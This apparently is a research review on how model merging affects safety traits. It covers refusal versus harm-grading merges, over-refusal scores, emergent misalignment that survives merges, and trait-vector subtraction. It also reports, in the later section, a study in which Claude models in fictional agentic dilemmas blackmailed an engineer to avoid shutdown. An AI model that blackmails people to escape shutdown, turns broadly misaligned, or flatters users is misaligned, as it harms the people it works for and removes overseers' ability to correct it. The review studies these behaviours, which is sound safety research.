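The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal rather than opposed, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but nearly orthogonal vectors can still interfere. Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in length, since the refuser's vector was four to five times as long as the grader's in every layer. TIES follows the larger change when signs conflict, so it chose the refuser's sign in 73.5% of those cases, which explains why grading disappeared completely. Length explains the result of plain averaging less well, because averaging halves both vectors regardless of length. Halving the grader's vector without adding the refuser's would show whether dilution alone destroys grading, but the paper reports no such test.

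The refusal model had about 29 times as much training data, so the team retrained it on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Large weight changes became about 40 times rarer.

| Model, with equal amounts of data | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Retrained refuser | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Merge by plain averaging or SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| Merge by TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% |
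| Merge by TIES after DARE | 20.0% | 29.2% |

Grading still collapsed under three of the methods, so the amount of data was not the whole cause. Choudhary and colleagues take the change under DARE as support for the magnitude account, since more grading survived when the refusal vector was shorter. But that merge kept only 26% of the grading and 37% of the refusal, which is worse than choosing a parent model at random to answer each prompt. The retrained refuser was also weaker at refusing before the merge, so the change could be due to its shorter vector or its weaker refusal. Scaling the two original vectors to the same length before merging would separate these explanations, but the team leaves that to future work. The team also tried only equal weights.

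The low scores may instead mean that merging changed how the model responds without destroying its ability to tell degrees of harm. Random guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, yet some merges scored below 1%. These models were probably refusing to grade, or answering in some other form, rather than grading badly. The parents had learned incompatible responses to harmful prompts, since one refuses them and the other almost never does. Gilestro's merges broke under similar conditions. Comparing the probabilities that a merged model gives to the four grades would be a simple way to test this explanation.

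The grader needed 76 of the model's 104 attention heads (units that carry information between word fragments) and the refuser needed 63, with 46 in common. Two random sets of those sizes would also share 46 on average, so the overlap is no evidence that grading and refusing use the same mechanism.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers often say alignment should make a model helpful, honest and harmless. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether merging can combine these traits. They used ten preference datasets to train five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct: one for each trait alone, one for helpfulness with honesty, and one for helpfulness with harmlessness. They merged each model's five versions using twelve existing methods and their own, RESM, which splits each task vector into its main directions and reduces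 the influence of changes that look like noise. For comparison, they trained single models on three mixtures of all the data.

Their harmlessness score is the average of two test scores. SALAD-Bench measures how safely a model responds to harmful prompts. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, and a higher score evidently means that the model answers more harmless prompts. The table lists the two scores separately.

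| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama chat model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama, honesty training | 59.0 | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama, harmlessness training | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Llama, best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Llama, plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama, RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
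| Mistral chat model | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral, honesty training | 40.6 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Mistral, harmlessness training | 41.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral, plain average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues report that RESM improved Llama by 15%, averaged over the three aims. More than three quarters of that gain comes from harmlessness, and all of the harmlessness gain comes from OR-Bench. The merged model refused far fewer harmless prompts but handled harmful ones slightly less safely than the chat model. On Mistral, RESM improved scores on both harmlessness tests.

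The team also concludes that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Honesty training made both models safer on harmful prompts, and it lowered their harmlessness scores only because they refused more harmless prompts. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score by three points but barely changed Llama's. None of the thirteen Mistral merges was as honest as the original chat model, although one of the five parent models was clearly more honest than that model.

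The comparison favours merging less than the paper implies. On each base model, only four of the thirteen merging methods beat the best of the three data mixtures. Testing more merging methods than mixtures also gave merging more chances to come out ahead by luck.

### Merging a chat model back towards its base

Merging an aligned model with the raw model it came from weakens everything that alignment training added. If safety were a single trait, all its measures should weaken together. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* tracked several of them. ToxiGen concerns hateful text, and a higher score is safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, and a lower score is safer. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right, measured here on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.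 These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| Chat model's weight | ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw base) | 43.2% | 56.2% | 19.4% | 42.4% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 43.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% | 44.1% | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 54.6% | 58.5% | 55.5% | 43.2% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 58.2% | 58.3% | 76.2% | 41.4% | 0.43 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4% | 56.4% | 77.1% | 39.8% | 0.53 |

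Moving a chat model a tenth of the way towards its base model removed 65% of the chat model's advantage on ToxiGen but lowered its instruction-following score by less than a point. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same step cut the ToxiGen score from 82.8% to 58.1%, slightly below the base model's 60.3%.

Merging hardly changed the models' hazardous knowledge, and there is little reason to expect that it would. Models learn hazardous facts in pretraining, and alignment training teaches them when not to share those facts. Both parent models therefore have the knowledge, and merging them will not remove it.

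Alignment training had made the model badly overconfident. Merging it back towards the base reduced the overconfidence steadily but worsened the ToxiGen results. Overconfidence misleads users about how far to trust the model, so calibration is also a safety trait, and for this pair of models it conflicts with the trait that ToxiGen measures.

The sudden drop in ToxiGen may reflect the test more than the models' behaviour. The paper describes ToxiGen as a test of how toxic a model's generated text is, but the evaluation software it used normally runs ToxiGen as a classification task, in which the model labels statements as hateful or not. The raw Gemma model and its merges up to a weight of 0.3 all scored exactly 43.2%, as they would if they gave the same answer to every question. If the test was run as a classification task, the drop is another case of merging damaging a model's ability to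 label harm, and it shows little about whether the merged models write hateful text.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far beyond that subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

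Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether a broad disposition persists after a merge. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) used public LoRA adapters that had learned to give either bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and each also made its model broadly misaligned. The table shows how much of this misalignment remained when one adapter was merged with the other, or with a harmless adapter of the same length.

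| Base model and partner | Partner's weight 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, other misaligned adapter | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen 14B, harmless adapter | 62% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 8B, other misaligned adapter | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 8B, harmless adapter | 45% | 5% | 1% |

Half of one adapter left almost no broad misalignment, yet half of each together left nearly all of it. A shared component would explain this. Suppose the two task vectors are c + u and c + v, where c is common to both. Their average is

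c + ½u + ½v

so the common part stays at full strength while everything else halves. The common part need not lie in the same weights, though. Two different sets of weight changes that push the model's activations in the same direction would also add up, so the experiment is better evidence of a shared effect than of a shared location.

When a harmful adapter was merged with a harmless one, broad misalignment usually faded before the narrow harm that the adapter had learned directly. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of a merge with Qwen's medical adapter, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice remained. Across all the adapters and weights, broad misalignment had faded significantly more than the narrow harm in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly less in none. Someone who merges in a suspect model and then asks only general questions may therefore miss any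 bad medical advice that remains. The strength of the harmless adapter also matters. When Zhou and Rodolà stopped matching the adapters' lengths, a 10% share of one strongly aligned adapter removed both kinds of harm.

### Do misaligned models share one cause?

Nadaf's results are the strongest evidence for a shared cause. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subjects, including code, and found that the main directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

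Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding these same directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment did not separate broad misalignment from the narrow task.

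The result is less encouraging for weight arithmetic. Nadaf subtracted the part of each fine-tune's weight change that matched these directions, only 0.3% of the change, and misalignment did not fall. Two other edits to finished models also failed, and in one the same directions re-formed in the part of the weights that Nadaf had cleared. All three edits translated the activation directions into weights in a similar way, so a better translation might still work.

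Nadaf also added together four adapters trained on bad data from different subjects. The main measure was how much more likely the model became to give misaligned answers, and the sum scored lower than three of the four separate adapters. Shared effects evidently don't accumulate without limit. But the measure is not very specific, because a model trained on four kinds of harmless data scored about as high as the sum.

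Other recent work suggests that there is more than one cause. Soligo and colleagues had extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice and found that the similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) repeated the comparison on two 32-billion-parameter models and added other kinds of training data. Directions from advice and general chat were similar to one another, but those from insecure code had low and sometimes negative similarity to them. Removing a model's own direction reduced its misalignment, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it increased its misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà merged two models that had both been trained on bad advice, so their merges come from the group with similar directions. Merging a bad-advice model with an insecure-code model would be a harder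 test.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three misaligned fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model. Three attention heads mattered in all of them, and activations from one model's heads could partly replace those in another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the spread of misalignment varied considerably between questions. In experiments on synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the aligned model had learned well. The evidence fits a partly shared cause that is strong among models trained on similar data and weak or absent between models trained on advice and models trained on code.

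### Subtracting one bad trait at a time

A more direct way to count traits is to remove one and see whether the others go with it. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, did this for evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found the activation direction s for each trait by comparing answers that show it with answers that do not. They then changed selected weight matrices by

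W ← W + α s wᵀ

where w combines the matrix's main input directions so that typical inputs move along s. A negative α suppresses the trait. No fine-tuning is needed, and the edit stays in the weights. The researchers told each model in its instructions to show the trait, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Trait subtracted | Llama: evil | Llama: hallucination | Llama: sycophancy | Qwen: evil | Qwen: hallucination | Qwen: sycophancy |
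|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 98 | 92 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Evil | 0 | 94 | 71 | 0 | 70 | 37 |
| Hallucination | 26 | 2 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Sycophancy | 63 | 89 | 15 | 43 | 58 | 3 |
| All three | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting evil from Llama removed nearly all of it and left hallucination almost unchanged, so evil can be removed separately. But subtracting hallucination from Llama also removed most of the evil, and subtracting it from Qwen nearly eliminated all three traits.

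The experiment's design may exaggerate these effects. Every test prompt instructed the model to misbehave, so an edit that made the model ignore such instructions would lower all three scores. On tests without those instructions, the edits had much smaller effects. Subtracting evil raised Llama's score on a test of moral judgment from 50% to 55%, and subtracting hallucination raised its score on a test of common misconceptions from 38% to 39%.

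Perin and colleagues also tested a method closer to merging, in which they subtracted ordinary task vectors made by fine-tuning. Subtracting all three vectors from Llama reduced its GSM8K score from 77% to 33%, whereas the new edits left it at 79%. The ordinary vectors also interfered with one another. The hallucination score was 26 after subtracting only the hallucination vector, but 45 after subtracting all three. Whether a model's character can be changed without losing skill therefore depends partly on how the vector is made.

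### How far does good behaviour spread?

If the effects of bad training can spread widely, the effects of good training might too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examines this using fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own with software tools could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 sometimes did such things. Nearly all of its harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers think this gap was largely responsible. Refusing harmful requests in chats evidently did not guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

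Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like the test. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. A smaller set of chats worked equally well, even though in them a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on these chats also improved behaviour in a separate, broader audit, whereas training on dilemmas much like the test did not. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

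Some training does reach a broader disposition, but other evidence suggests this is hard to achieve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The misaligned documents changed behaviour in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was later trained in reasoning. The kind of document the model was trained on made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that their improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. The two teams used different models, documents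 and tests, so the disagreement could have several causes.

None of these three teams merged models, but their results are relevant to what a merged model can inherit from an aligned parent. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, a broad bad disposition faded before the narrow behaviour that produced it did. If a good disposition fades the same way, a merged model could still refuse what its aligned parent was trained to refuse, but no longer behave well in situations that the training did not cover.

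Merging models that have each learned part of a broad trait may also fail to produce the whole trait. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In 23.7% of cases, an oracle trained on two tasks together could extract a secret word that the other model was hiding, though nobody had trained it to do so. Oracles trained on either task alone succeeded in at most 9.5% of cases, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. The best weighted sum of their task vectors reproduced only 37% of the jointly trained oracle's weight change, measured by its energy. If a model's good character similarly depends on learning several things together, merging models trained separately on each will not produce it.

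### Traits that merging studies have hardly tested

Researchers have tested many merged models on whether they refuse direct harmful requests, but fewer for over-refusal or vulnerability to jailbreaks. Evidence about grading harm comes mainly from one pair of very small models. Some research has looked at honesty, but Yang and colleagues measured it by hallucination, which can result from ignorance as well as dishonesty.

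Honesty under pressure is a different trait. A model has it if it still gives the answer it knows is right when a user objects or when its instructions reward a false one. Perin and colleagues came closest to testing this with their sycophancy scores, but they edited single chat models and did not merge them with specialists in a skill. Published merging experiments have also hardly tested how models behave in long tasks with tools, such as whether they hide their mistakes or resist being shut down. A developer could test these traits without a new merging method by running dilemmas like Kutasov's on an aligned parent, a specialist and their merge, then calculating the share of safety recovered for each trait separately.
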